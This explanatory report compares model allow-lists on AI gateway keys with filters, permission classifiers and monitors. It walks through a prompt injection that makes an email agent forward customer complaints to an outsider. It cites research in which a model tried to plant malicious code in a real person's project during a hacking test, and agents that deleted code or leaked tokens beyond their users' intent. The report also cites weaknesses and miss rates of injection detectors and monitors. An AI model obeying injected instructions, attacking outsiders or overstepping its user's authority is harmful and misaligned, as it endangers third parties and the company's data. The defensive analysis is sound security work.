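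The restriction also applies only to calls made with this credential. An intruder can run a freely downloadable model elsewhere. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the best of these just four to seven months behind the leading closed models, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap at six to seven months.

### The email agent's ceiling under three lists

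Step 4 refers to "the strongest model" as though models had a single ranking, which isn't quite true. In ExploitGym, for example, Claude Opus 4.7 had 7 successes and the older Opus 4.6 had 15. A more exact definition takes each task separately:

**ceiling(list) = all the tasks that at least one model on the list can do**

Adding a model to the list can enlarge this set but never shrink it. On any given test, the set contains at least as many tasks as the best single model completes. If each model works alone, the size of the set is at most the sum of all the models' scores, and it reaches that sum only if no two models succeed at the same task.

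Suppose the four models in the email agent's company performed like four of the models in ExploitGym. "Small" has 7 successes, like Opus 4.7, and "medium" has 15, like Opus 4.6. "Large" has 120, like GPT-5.5, and "frontier" has 157, like Mythos Preview. None of the four real models is small, so these numbers only illustrate the arithmetic.

| Effective list | How the agent might get it | Best single model | Most the list could allow |
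|---|---|---|---|
| small | Its key lists only "small" | 7 | 7 |
| small, medium | Its key's list is blank, but the team's list applies | 15 | 22 |
| small, medium, large, frontier | Neither the key nor the team has a list | 157 | 299 |

A blank list on the key raises the best score only from 7 to 15, but if the team has no list either, the best score reaches 157. Blocking only "frontier" would still leave the agent with "large" and a best score of 120, so a company worried about exploits should probably block more than the top model.

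A credential's capability ceiling can also rise while its list of models stays the same. AISI's latest tests of Mythos Preview used a newer version than its earlier tests. The newer version completed a second simulated attack, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts. If the provider had offered both versions under one name, a gateway that checks names would have treated them alike.

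AISI also found that raising a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved its progress through the simulated attacks by up to 59%, and that doing so took no particular technical skill. An agent with no spending limit may therefore do better than the same model did in a test with a fixed budget.

### Models that need their own keys

The highest scores usually come from models with their safeguards off or relaxed. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 that way. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, but OpenAI notes that its published results reflect Daybreak Blue, a level of access ordinary customers do not get by default. An intruder who reaches the public version of a frontier model may get much less capability than the scores suggest.

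Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, are the same model under two names. Anyone can buy Fable 5.1. When its safety classifiers flag a request about cybersecurity, most interfaces pass it to the older Opus 4.8, and Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 is nearly identical to Opus 4.8 on such tasks. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards, and only people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted can call it directly. An agent attempting an attack could gain more by switching from Fable 5.1 to Mythos 5.1 than by switching from a medium model to a large one. A budget wouldn't necessarily discourage the switch, since The Hacker News (2026) reported that the previous pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, cost the same per token.

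OpenAI also has a vetting programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which offers security professionals models with fewer safeguards. It has a separate model for this work, GPT-5.6-Cyber. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers used it to find two previously unknown flaws in V8, which an attacker could have combined to escape the browser's sandbox. Defenders need a model that will help with such work, but a program that sorts email doesn't.

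A provider that vets a company before giving it access to a model with relaxed safeguards may know nothing about the company's individual programs. If the company then adds that model to its gateway, the company's own lists determine which programs can call it. A wildcard that permits every model from that provider would probably include the new one, so a key created months earlier for routine work could call it. It is safer to list the model only on separate keys and give those keys only to the approved team. The company can then revoke them in an emergency without interrupting anyone else.

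AI developers have an even stronger reason to separate keys, because they also hold models they do not sell. Anthropic makes "helpful-only" versions during training that have no safeguards. Unreleased models are also risky because nobody has finished testing how they behave. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, the company's first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, had to pass an alignment evaluation before internal use. OpenAI also restricted access for an initial period and paused any work that did not comply with the new safeguards. A key that automatically covered every internal model would undermine this staged access, since an agent could call the new model on the first day.

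Governments can add their own restrictions. At the US government's request, OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. A partner in such a preview would have good reason to know which of its programs could call the model. An allow-list on each key is a simple way to control and record that access.

### Harm a short list doesn't prevent

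A short list limits which models an agent can call, but an intruder can still do plenty of harm with the permitted ones. Those models refuse some harmful requests, but not all. Anthropic gave Haiku 5.5, working as a coding agent, 61 requests that broke its rules, such as writing malware, and ran each one ten times. The model refused 84.3% of them, a rate close to those of the larger models in its family. A weaker model can also be easier to hijack, as Haiku 5.5 was compared with Opus 5.5 in one of Anthropic's tests. A short list may therefore slightly raise the chance of a hijacking while reducing what the attacker gains.

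A hijacked agent can also run up a large bill on a permitted model. TomTom points out that limiting the number of requests isn't enough, because one chat turn can cost a thousand times as much as another, depending on how much text goes into it. It recommends capping the length of both the input and the output, counting tokens where the provider reports them, and setting a spending cap with the provider as a fallback. If the provider reports usage only at the end of each answer, an agent that sends many requests at once can exceed its limit before the first count arrives, so TomTom also suggests limiting simultaneous requests.

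Finally, a model list does not restrict an agent's other tools. If the company later lets its email agent issue refunds, a hidden instruction in a customer's message could cause the agent to send money to a stranger, and only ordinary calls to "small" would pass through the gateway. For tools with real-world effects, TomTom advises putting a confirmation step in the company's own server code. Telling the model to check first is much weaker, because the attacker may already be steering it.

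## The case for judging what a request says and does instead

An allow-list checks a request by the model's name, but harm often depends on other things. A hijacked email agent that can issue refunds could steal money using only "small", while a developer could use "frontier" to find and fix the company's own security flaws. A name check would allow the theft, and it would block the developer's work unless their key lists "frontier". On this view, a company should rely more on later checks, which examine what a request contains or what an agent does with the answer.

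Sometimes even knowing the action isn't enough to tell whether it is harmful. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, give the example of a refund that an agent may issue under an active delegation but not after the delegation is revoked, even if the model, amount and recipient stay the same. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) points out that the same command to upload code can be routine or a leak, depending on where the code goes.

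Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes real accidents in which agents deleted remote copies of code after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to alter a live database. Anthropic attributes all three to a model taking more initiative than its user intended, and a list of permitted models does nothing to prevent that.

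### One request in time order

Suppose the company also lets its email agent forward messages to colleagues. A stranger's email contains hidden text telling the agent to forward the last 50 complaints to an outside address. The agent puts the email into a prompt and sends it to "small", as usual. Eight controls could stop the attack or reveal it, roughly in this order:

| Control | What it can examine | What has already happened | How it errs | Main cost |
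|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway refusal | Key and model name | No model has run | Permits misuse of a listed model; refuses good uses of an unlisted one | Keeping lists up to date |
| Prompt filter | Text going to the model | The agent has fetched the email | Misses disguised attacks; blocks harmless text that resembles one | A small classifier on each request |
| Provider's safety classifier | The prompt, and the answer as the model writes it | The model may have written part of the answer | Blocks legitimate work in sensitive fields; ignores harms outside its categories | Extra computing and lost work |
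| Output filter | The finished answer | The model has run, and the company owes for it | Misses answers that look ordinary out of context | Delay and extra computing |
| Tool-permission check | The proposed action and the user's instructions | The agent has chosen an action but not taken it | Misjudges what the user authorised | Another model call for riskier actions |
| Log monitoring | The record of the session | The agent has acted | Raises mostly false alerts when attacks are rare | Analysts' time |
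| Spend alert | Tokens or money used | The company has incurred the cost | Misses cheap attacks; fires on busy days | Very little |
| Audit | Records and consequences | Days or weeks may have passed | Misses whatever the logs or the sample left out | Skilled reviewers' time |

The gateway finds "small" on the key's list and forwards the request, as it would a request for an honest email. Gateway vendors don't present model lists as a complete defence. Openlayer, for example, offers them alongside content guardrails, which inspect text, and usage limits, which cap spending.

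### Filters on the text

A prompt filter is the first control that might catch the hidden instruction. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested seven detectors that could serve as this filter. One scored above 0.98 out of 1 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed attacks and false alarms, when tested on data like its training data. But it also wrongly flagged about a third of the harmless prompts in a set on security-related subjects. Shire and Kim tried the full range of thresholds for the three detectors they trained themselves, and found none that kept F1 at 0.95 or higher while flagging at most 10% of those harmless prompts.

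The test prompts were chosen to provoke mistakes, so a filter should do better on ordinary messages. But customers do paste suspicious emails into their messages to ask whether the emails are genuine, and these filters misjudge that kind of text. If the filter blocks such a message, the model never receives it, so no later control can correct the mistake.

Tuning a filter to raise fewer false alarms makes it miss more attacks. *From Detection to Decision* (2026) compared several detectors on a varied mix of prompts. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the detectors caught between 0.9% and 12.5% of the attacks.

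According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, the safety classifiers on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger them. If they block an answer partway through, the customer pays for the input and for whatever the model has already written.

These classifiers screen for particular dangers, mainly in cybersecurity and biology. An instruction to forward complaints fits neither category and would probably pass. Jing and colleagues found that content categories work poorly for deciding whether an action is permitted. They tested eight guardrail set-ups on 80 actions that an agent was authorised to take and 80 that it was not. Qwen3Guard, which sorts text into fixed types of unsafe content, let through 72 of the 80 forbidden actions.

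Requests with good and bad purposes can look alike even within the subject a classifier covers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Because of this ambiguity, Anthropic released Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology requests. It later retrained the classifier and cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. The new version still deliberately blocks some requests that are very likely harmless. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions, went to an older model in a test that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, ran before Fable 5's launch.

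Classifiers with a narrower target interrupt far less work. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It flagged 0.05% of Anthropic's production traffic, compared with 0.38% for the previous generation. The new system checks the answer in batches as the model writes it. The previous generation added 23% to computing costs. To save money, the new one runs a cheap check on every exchange and a more expensive one only on those that look suspicious.

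A company can also filter the answer before the agent acts on it. In the example, the answer is an instruction to forward 50 messages, which is hard to distinguish from normal work without knowing who should receive them. Giving the filter both the request and the answer helps. When Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack two systems, the one that checked both together had about half as many serious weaknesses per attempt as the one that checked them separately, but it cost about 50% more to run.

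### Checks on what the agent does

A tool-permission check is probably the best place to stop this attack, because it examines the action just before the agent takes it. Claude Code has one called auto mode, in which a classifier approves or blocks riskier actions so that the user doesn't have to. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands. It doesn't read the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the results of earlier tool calls, where hostile instructions usually arrive. A similar check on the email agent could detect that nobody had asked the agent to send complaints outside the company, whatever the stranger's email said.

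The classifier first makes a fast yes-or-no decision, then reasons more carefully about anything it flagged. Anthropic tested it on 10,000 real actions by agents working for its staff, 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless actions wrongly blocked | Unwanted actions missed | Artificial leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
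| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage prevents most of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% comes from a small sample, so the true rate could be quite different. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some proposed changes has not clearly agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

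Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, later attacked the classifier with artificial examples and shared the successful ones with Anthropic, which then strengthened the classifier. The miss rate across Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

Human approval, the usual alternative, did much worse than auto mode in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding project and replaced one permission request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. People may take less care with a test project than with their own work, but Claude Code's ordinary users also approve 97% of permission requests.

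A permission check can look effective even when it is failing. Jing and colleagues asked a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to explain each decision in a set format. In every run, it gave no usable decision for at least 117 of the 160 cases. The system blocked an action whenever it had no decision, so a count of blocked attacks would have made the check look good. Another set-up, built on OpenAI's GPT-OSS Safeguard, judged all 160 cases correctly but refused 174 of 767 permitted requests on a harder set of access rules.

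### Checks after the fact

If the first five controls miss the attack, the complaints have left the company, but log monitoring can still reveal what happened. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested detectors that read the record of a finished session. They calculated that if 2% of sessions contained a successful hijacking, one simple detector would raise about 12 false alerts for every real one. Detectors trained on one set of agent records did no better than chance on another.

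AlignmentCheck, a published monitor that uses a language model to check whether each step serves a goal the user didn't set, performed better on unfamiliar records. With an open Llama model, it flagged 90% of hijacked sessions and 17.3% of harmless ones. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, fewer than one alert in ten would be real. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 3.8% of harmless sessions, and about one alert in three would be real at the same hijacking rate.

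A spend alert would probably miss the email attack, since forwarding 50 messages costs almost nothing. It is more useful against a thief who uses a stolen key heavily.

An audit can establish how much harm an agent did and whether anyone had asked for it. Anthropic used a model to review Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Among sessions in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so other differences between the users may explain part of the gap. An audit helps a company decide which controls to change, but it can't retrieve the forwarded complaints. It can also come late. A theft at METR, a group that evaluates AI models, went unnoticed for three weeks.

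### What the gateway gains by ignoring content

Because the gateway compares names, it can act before the model runs and doesn't need to judge anyone's purpose. As long as its settings stay the same, it gives the same answer for the same key and model name, so an attacker can't change the answer by rewording the prompt. But the gateway also can't distinguish the email agent's normal work from the theft of 50 complaints.

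Later checks can take purpose into account, but they either rely on probabilities or act after the damage. When Jing and colleagues repeated some of their tests with different random seeds, the same model and instructions produced different numbers of permitted and blocked actions. An agent may also get several attempts, since auto mode stops a session only after three refusals in a row. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of three would succeed would be 1 − 0.83³, or about 43%. The true figure is probably lower, because a classifier that blocks one version of a command will often block the next.

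### When hostile requests are rare

False alarms matter more as attacks become rarer. In an invented example, a company's programs send 100,000 requests, of which 10 are hostile. A filter catches 95% of the hostile requests and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Harmless | 999.9 | 98,990.1 | 99,990 |
| **Total** | **1,009.4** | **98,990.6** | **100,000** |

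The share of flags that are real is called the filter's precision:

**precision = 9.5 ÷ 1,009.4 ≈ 0.9%**

So fewer than one flag in a hundred marks a real attack. Reviewing the flags by hand, at five minutes each, takes about 84 hours. If the filter blocks requests automatically, it blocks about 1,000 legitimate requests to stop nine or ten attacks. For half the flags to mark real attacks, the filter could wrongly flag only about one harmless request in 10,500.

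The invented filter is also better than many real ones. At the same 1% rate of false flags, the best detector in *From Detection to Decision* would catch about one of the ten attacks. *StepShield* (2026) tested a language model as a judge of whether agents were misbehaving. It caught 95.4% of the cases of misbehaviour and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the other cases. About 60% of its alerts were correct, but 8.1% of the test cases involved misbehaviour, whereas only ten of the 100,000 requests are attacks. If the judge performed equally well on those requests, it would catch nine or ten of the attacks and raise about 5,600 false alerts.

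A second stage can remove most false flags. Auto mode's careful stage cut the false-flag rate from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the share of missed actions from 6.6% to 17%. If a second stage changed the invented filter's results in the same proportions, about 47 false flags and 8.4 real ones would remain. Roughly one flag in seven would then be real, and a small security team could manage that many.

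An allow-list's results on the same traffic would depend instead on which models the requests named. The gateway would refuse all ten hostile requests if they named models missing from their keys' lists, and none if they named permitted models. It would raise no false alarms as long as the legitimate programs requested only models on their own lists.

### When a classifier and an allow-list meet

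A company can use both kinds of control, but they may interact in ways its administrators don't expect. The fallback that sends Fable 5.1's flagged requests to an older model also covers several other models in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's documentation as of November 2026. It is separate from the fallback that Claude Code uses when a model is unavailable. The replacement depends on the original model and the subject:

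| Original model | After a cybersecurity flag | After a biology flag |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, Fable 5 or Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | Refusal |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Sonnet 5 | Refusal |

Before switching, Claude Code checks whether the allow-list permits the replacement. If it doesn't, the developer gets a refusal and the session stays on the original model.

Suppose a company's allow-list permits Fable 5.1 and every Sonnet model but no Opus model. A developer opens a project that contains old security tests and asks Fable 5.1 to fix a login page. The first request of a session also includes information about the project, which can trigger the cybersecurity classifier even if the developer asked for nothing unusual. If it does, Claude Code would normally rerun the request on Opus 4.8, but the list excludes that model, so the developer gets no answer. The developer would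 have gotten one if only the allow-list or only the classifier had been in place. The company can avoid this by adding Opus 4.8 to the list, but developers could then select that model directly too.

Programs that call the Claude API directly get no automatic fallback unless the customer configures one. Without a fallback, the API answers a blocked request with code 200, which normally means success, and records the refusal in a separate field. A count of 403 errors would therefore miss these refusals.

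The allow-list can also change which model checks the agent's actions. Auto mode's classifier is a model, and the list may exclude the default one. If it does, Claude Code uses the session's own model instead, or an Opus model if the session is running on Fable. Outside Anthropic's own API, Claude Code doesn't check that Opus model against the allow-list. An administrator who shortens the list should therefore find out which model will approve the agent's commands afterwards.

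## The case for leaving developers free to choose models

Whoever writes an allow-list must predict which models a program will need. People who favour free choice argue that these predictions soon go out of date, that a refused call can stop a product from working, that waiting for approval slows developers down, and that many good designs need several models. Kilo's *Model Access Controls* sets out the rules for a set of AI coding tools built on this view. A company's owners can block particular models or providers, and the team can use everything else, including models released later.

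Models change quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, and LiteLLM's manual already uses GPT-6.1 in its examples. The manual is itself out of date in places. One example requests gpt-6-luna, but the note above it explains why gpt-5.6-luna should fail. Claude Code's default model for subscribers to Anthropic's Max plan has changed from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 and then to Opus 5.5. Providers also retire old models, and a key restricted to a retired model can't call any model until someone edits its list.

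### What a refused call costs

Suppose a provider retires the model behind "small", and a developer updates the email agent to call its replacement, "small-2". If nobody has added "small-2" to the agent's key, the gateway returns a 403 error and customers' emails go unsorted. A careful developer would have written code to hold the messages and raise an alarm, but an agent that has never had a request refused may crash.

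When a model is blocked, software can switch to a permitted one, which keeps people working but can mislead them. In Claude Code, a user who types the name of a blocked model gets an error, but if the name comes from a saved setting, the session starts on the default model with a warning. Anthropic says Claude Code warns interactive users when it replaces the model of a subagent (a helper that the main agent starts), but not when it replaces the model of a "teammate" in a group of agents. A developer comparing two models as teammates could therefore test the same one twice without knowing it.

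The burden of approvals is harder to measure. An administrator can edit the list of allowed models in a minute, but a company may want a security review first, and a developer can't plan around a review with no deadline. A developer tired of waiting may borrow a colleague's less restricted key. That would leave the company worse off than if it had approved the request, because the borrowed key probably gives access to more models than the developer asked for.

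### Designs that use several models

In a planner-executor design, a strong model decides how to do a task and a cheaper one carries out the steps. Claude Code has a setting for this called `opusplan`, which uses Opus while the user is in planning mode and switches to Sonnet to write the code. The average price per token depends on how much of the work the planner does:

**average price = s × P + (1 − s) × p**

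If a strong planner model costs five times as much per token as the executor model and uses 10% of the tokens, the average price per token is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4 times the executor's price, compared with 5 times for using the strong model throughout. How much quality the pairing keeps is less clear, because Anthropic describes the benefit only in general terms.

An adviser design works the other way round. The cheap model does the task and decides for itself when to consult a stronger one.

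A list with one model breaks these designs to different degrees:

- **Planner and executor.** If the list contains only Sonnet, `opusplan` still runs, but Sonnet does the planning too. A developer who builds the same design directly on the API, with one key that lists only the executor, gets a refusal at the first planning call.
- **Adviser.** If the list excludes the adviser's model, Claude Code turns the adviser off for the session. If the user named the adviser on the command line, Claude Code normally exits with an error instead.
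- **Backup models.** Claude Code can try up to three other models when the main one is overloaded or unavailable. It drops any that the list excludes and doesn't confirm the remaining ones at startup, so a developer might discover during an outage that there is no backup.
- **Cheap helpers.** Some subagents use whatever model the main conversation uses, so switching to Opus moves their work to Opus as well. A developer can assign them a smaller model, but not if Opus is the only one on the list.

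The adviser design is the hardest to combine with a short list of allowed models. A planner can run at a fixed point that ordinary code or a person controls, but an adviser is useful because the cheap model can call it at any time. If someone hijacks the cheap model, its calls to the adviser are indistinguishable at the gateway from legitimate ones.

None of these designs needs every model, though, and most need two or three. That is a good reason not to limit a credential to one model, but only a weak argument against allowlists in general.

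### Release day under five kinds of rule

Suppose a company approved Fable 5 before Fable 5.1 existed. Whether its developers could use Fable 5.1 on the day it came out would depend on how the administrator had written the rule:

| Rule | Example | Is Fable 5.1 permitted on release day? | What an administrator must do to change that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact names | `claude-fable-5`, matched exactly | No | Add the new name to each list |
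| Name prefix | `claude-fable-5` and anything that extends it | Yes | Block the new model or switch to exact names |
| Wildcard | `anthropic/*` | Yes, along with every other new Anthropic model | Replace or override the wildcard |
| Access group | "production-models" | No, if the group names its models individually | Add the model to the group once |
| Block-list | Everything except certain models | Yes, unless the company has blocked Anthropic altogether | Add the new model to the block-list |

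These rules only determine which models are permitted. A gateway that hasn't been set up to serve the new model, Fable 5.1, will reject requests for it even if the list permits them.

Claude Code uses the prefix rule by default. This is convenient for dated versions, because the entry `claude-sonnet-4-5` also matches `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929`. But it also means `claude-fable-5` allows Fable 5.1, because the newer model's name is the older one's with "-1" added, and `claude-opus-5` likewise allows Opus 5.5.

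A developer can be switched to a new model without choosing it. The first time someone who connects directly to Anthropic's API runs Claude Code version 2.1.257 or later, Claude Code replaces a saved preference for `claude-fable-5` with the alias "fable", which points to Fable 5.1. The user sees a brief "(auto-updated)" notice once. Under a prefix rule, staff at a company that had tested and approved only Fable 5 could therefore end up using Fable 5.1 after a routine software update.

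Anthropic later added two settings for administrators who want to hold back a release. One makes each full or partial model name on the list match only the version it names. The other, `deniedModels`, blocks particular models even if the list permits them. Opus 5.5 already worked in Claude Code 2.1.280, but versions before 2.1.283 ignore both settings, so administrators also have to require 2.1.283 or later.

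The Default option is another gap. With ordinary prefix matching, a list of "sonnet" and "haiku" still lets developers select Default, which uses the model Anthropic has chosen for the account, now usually Opus 5.5. An administrator can prevent this by turning on a separate setting that applies the list to Default too.

On Kilo's block-list, blocking a provider also blocks all its future models, but blocking one model does not block its successor. A company that blocks today's most capable model to limit what its agents can do would have to update the list at every release. Exact names and groups avoid this problem, and a group is much less work when hundreds of keys need the same new model.

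### Bedrock's change of default

Amazon moved towards free choice in October 2025. Until then, a Bedrock customer had to enable each model on a Model Access page before anyone in the account could call it. AWS retired that page. *Simplified model access in Amazon Bedrock*, published by AWS, explains that customers now automatically get access to all the serverless models in their region, meaning those that AWS runs without the customer setting up any machines. Customers who want to restrict models do so through the access policies they write.

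Existing policies still applied, so a model that a company had explicitly denied stayed blocked. Companies that had relied on the page lost protection, because a program with broad permission to use Bedrock was no longer limited to the models somebody had enabled. AWS also withdrew the permission that had controlled who could enable models, so any policy that depended on it stopped working. Anthropic's models still require a form before first use, but one submission from an organisation's main account covers all the accounts beneath it.

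AWS says the change speeds up development "dramatically" but gives no figures. It still prefers a policy that denies every model except approved ones. It calls listing blocked models impractical because somebody must update the list whenever a new model appears.

Even that kind of policy can let new models in. One of AWS's examples approves any model matching `amazon.nova-*` and a specific dated version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it would admit a new Nova model on release day but block a new Sonnet. An administrator who copied the example might not notice that it treats the two companies' models differently.

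### Are weaker models easier to hijack?

A list that holds only weak models may raise the chance of a hijacking while lowering what the hijacker gains, so a company has to weigh the two together:

**expected harm = chance of a hijacking × harm if it happens**

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. In one scenario, which is close to the email agent's job, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent messages, and hidden text in a marketing email tells it to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, also hid it from the user.

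Attacks succeeded less often against the larger Claude models, with success rates of 1.3% against Haiku 4.5, 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% against Opus 4.5. Of the three, only Haiku had its step-by-step reasoning switched on, so size may not be the only reason for the difference.

Other research gives a less consistent picture. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, planted hidden instructions in files, terminal output and other material that 19 models had to read while doing long computing tasks. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) compared several sizes of the open model Qwen-2.5. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tested attacks that tamper with the agent's task, including on two generations of Claude Sonnet. These are the shares of attacks that succeeded with no added defence:

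| Test | What differs | Smaller or older model | Larger or newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues | Size | Claude Haiku 4.5: 1.3% | Claude Opus 4.5: 0.5% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Size | Gemma 3 12B: 18.7% | Gemma 3 27B: 13.8% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Size | Qwen2.5 14B: 20.9% | Qwen2.5 32B: 25.7% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Size | GPT-5 Nano: 8.4% | GPT-5: 26.3% |
| *Readable Before Actionable* | Size | Qwen-2.5 7B: 47.0% | Qwen-2.5 14B: 42.5% |
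| Nguyen and colleagues | Generation | GPT-5: 26.3% | GPT-5.4: 12.6% |
| *Beyond Instruction Override* | Generation | Claude Sonnet 4: 20.6% | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 11.1% |

Each test used its own attacks, so only figures within a row are comparable. Both newer models did better than their predecessors, but larger models did better than smaller ones in some families and worse in others. GPT-5 did badly because it often treated the hidden instructions as a necessary part of its job. It carried them out and then finished the user's task, which it completed in 94.3% of the attacked runs. A less able model might have failed to do one of the two.

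*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) tested 13 models on injections in web pages and found that small models followed them 4.2% of the time, compared with 1.2% for large models and 0.6% for medium ones. But some models scored low on certain page formats only because they failed to produce a usable answer, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model resists injections.

A model's maker and training seem to affect its resistance to attacks more than its size does. In the contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a hard science test, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against the first and 4.8% against the second. Across all the models, the link between ability and resistance was weak and could easily have been due to chance. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), which tested attacks on AI-written compliance documents, found average success rates of 89.7%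 against the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, 55.8% against GPT-4o and 10.7% against Claude Sonnet 5. Even against Sonnet 5, 45% of the attacks that tried to make it falsify information succeeded. Someone who wanted the email agent to label a false claim as a refund would attempt roughly the same kind of attack.

The software around the model can matter as much as the model itself. On a set of especially successful attacks, Nguyen and colleagues cut the average success rate from 58.2% to 14.3% by adding explicit instructions to ignore injected commands. They also repeated 456 cases in which an attack had worked in their own simple agent program, this time using Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and only 102 worked again. A developer worried about "small" could therefore try a better prompt or agent program before asking for a stronger model.

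### When the stronger model is the safer choice

Suppose "small" resists hijacking as well as Haiku 4.5 does, and "large" as well as Opus 4.5 does. An attempt is then 2.6 times as likely to succeed against "small" as against "large" (1.3 ÷ 0.5). By the formula above, "small" is the safer choice only if a hijacking of "large" would do more than 2.6 times as much harm as a hijacking of "small".

It probably wouldn't for stealing customers' emails, since either model can forward a message, and "large" would be safer. The answer changes for breaking into other systems. In the earlier illustration based on ExploitGym, "small" exploited 7 flaws and "large" exploited 120, about 17 times as many, which easily outweighs the difference in resistance. The choice therefore depends on what the agent can access. An agent that can run commands inside the company's network has many opportunities to exploit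 flaws, while one that can only label and forward emails has few.

A persistent attacker would also eventually succeed against either model. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success as in the contest, 100 malicious emails would have a 73% chance of hijacking "small" and a 39% chance of hijacking "large". Ordinary attackers would likely succeed less often, because they can't see the agent's conversation as the contestants could. Still, a company can't rely on model choice alone to keep an agent from being hijacked.

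The argument is about *which* model to list. A list containing only "large" is as short as one containing only "small", and it still prevents the agent from calling "frontier". The evidence does, however, count against leaving an old model on a key's list for years because nobody has time to approve its successor.

### Agents that misbehave on their own

An agent may cause harm even when no outsider has hijacked it. In July 2026, during one of AISI's hacking tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in the software project of a real person who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which AISI published in October, replayed the incident with simulated tools on seven models. Opus 5.5 never attacked, but the other six often did, even in situations where they said, when asked, that the attack would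 harm real people.

They also built 100 simulated scenarios in which a model working on a hacking exercise could attack somebody outside it. There, the Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less often than it did. These are the shares of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

| Developer | Earlier model | Later models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8: 8% | Mythos 5: 60%; Opus 5: 1%; Mythos 5.1: 0.3%; Opus 5.5: 0% |
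| OpenAI | GPT-5.5: 0% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 7%; GPT-6 Astra: 32% |

A company that let its developers move from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 would have got a much more dangerous agent, at least in this kind of work, and blocking the later move to Opus 5.5 would have kept that agent in use. OpenAI's models got worse with each release, though GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because 89% of its runs included a statement that its tools were returning made-up results.

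The improvement in the Claude models may be smaller than it appears. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models considered this far more often. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the change came from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test. A low score also does not always reflect good intentions. When Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 held back, they mostly cited practical obstacles in their reasoning, so they might attack more often where attacking is easier.

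A company would do better to run a short trial of each new model and then decide promptly whether to switch, because on these results always updating and always staying on the old model are both risky.

### Compromises

Another option is to issue a separate key for each task or stage, so that the planner's key allows only the strong model and the executor's key allows only the cheap one. This preserves the design and keeps each key's list short, but the separation works only if the executor cannot read the planner's key. If both keys are stored in the same program's settings, an attacker who controls that program can use both models.

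A small platform team can test new models and add the good ones to an access group that many keys share. LiteLLM lets all the keys in a group draw on one budget, which limits how much a company spends on a new model while it learns how the model behaves. However, one hijacked agent could spend the whole shared budget. In Kilo, a group can give some members extra models, but never one on the organisation's block-list.

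A developer who wants to try a new model can get a temporary second key that allows it and expires after, for example, a week, while the product keeps running on its old key. Because the second key expires by itself, nobody has to remember to remove it. For interactive work, Claude Code also lets a company run its own check before a requested model switch. The check can ask the user to confirm the switch instead of refusing it, but this doesn't work for an unattended agent because no user is there to answer.

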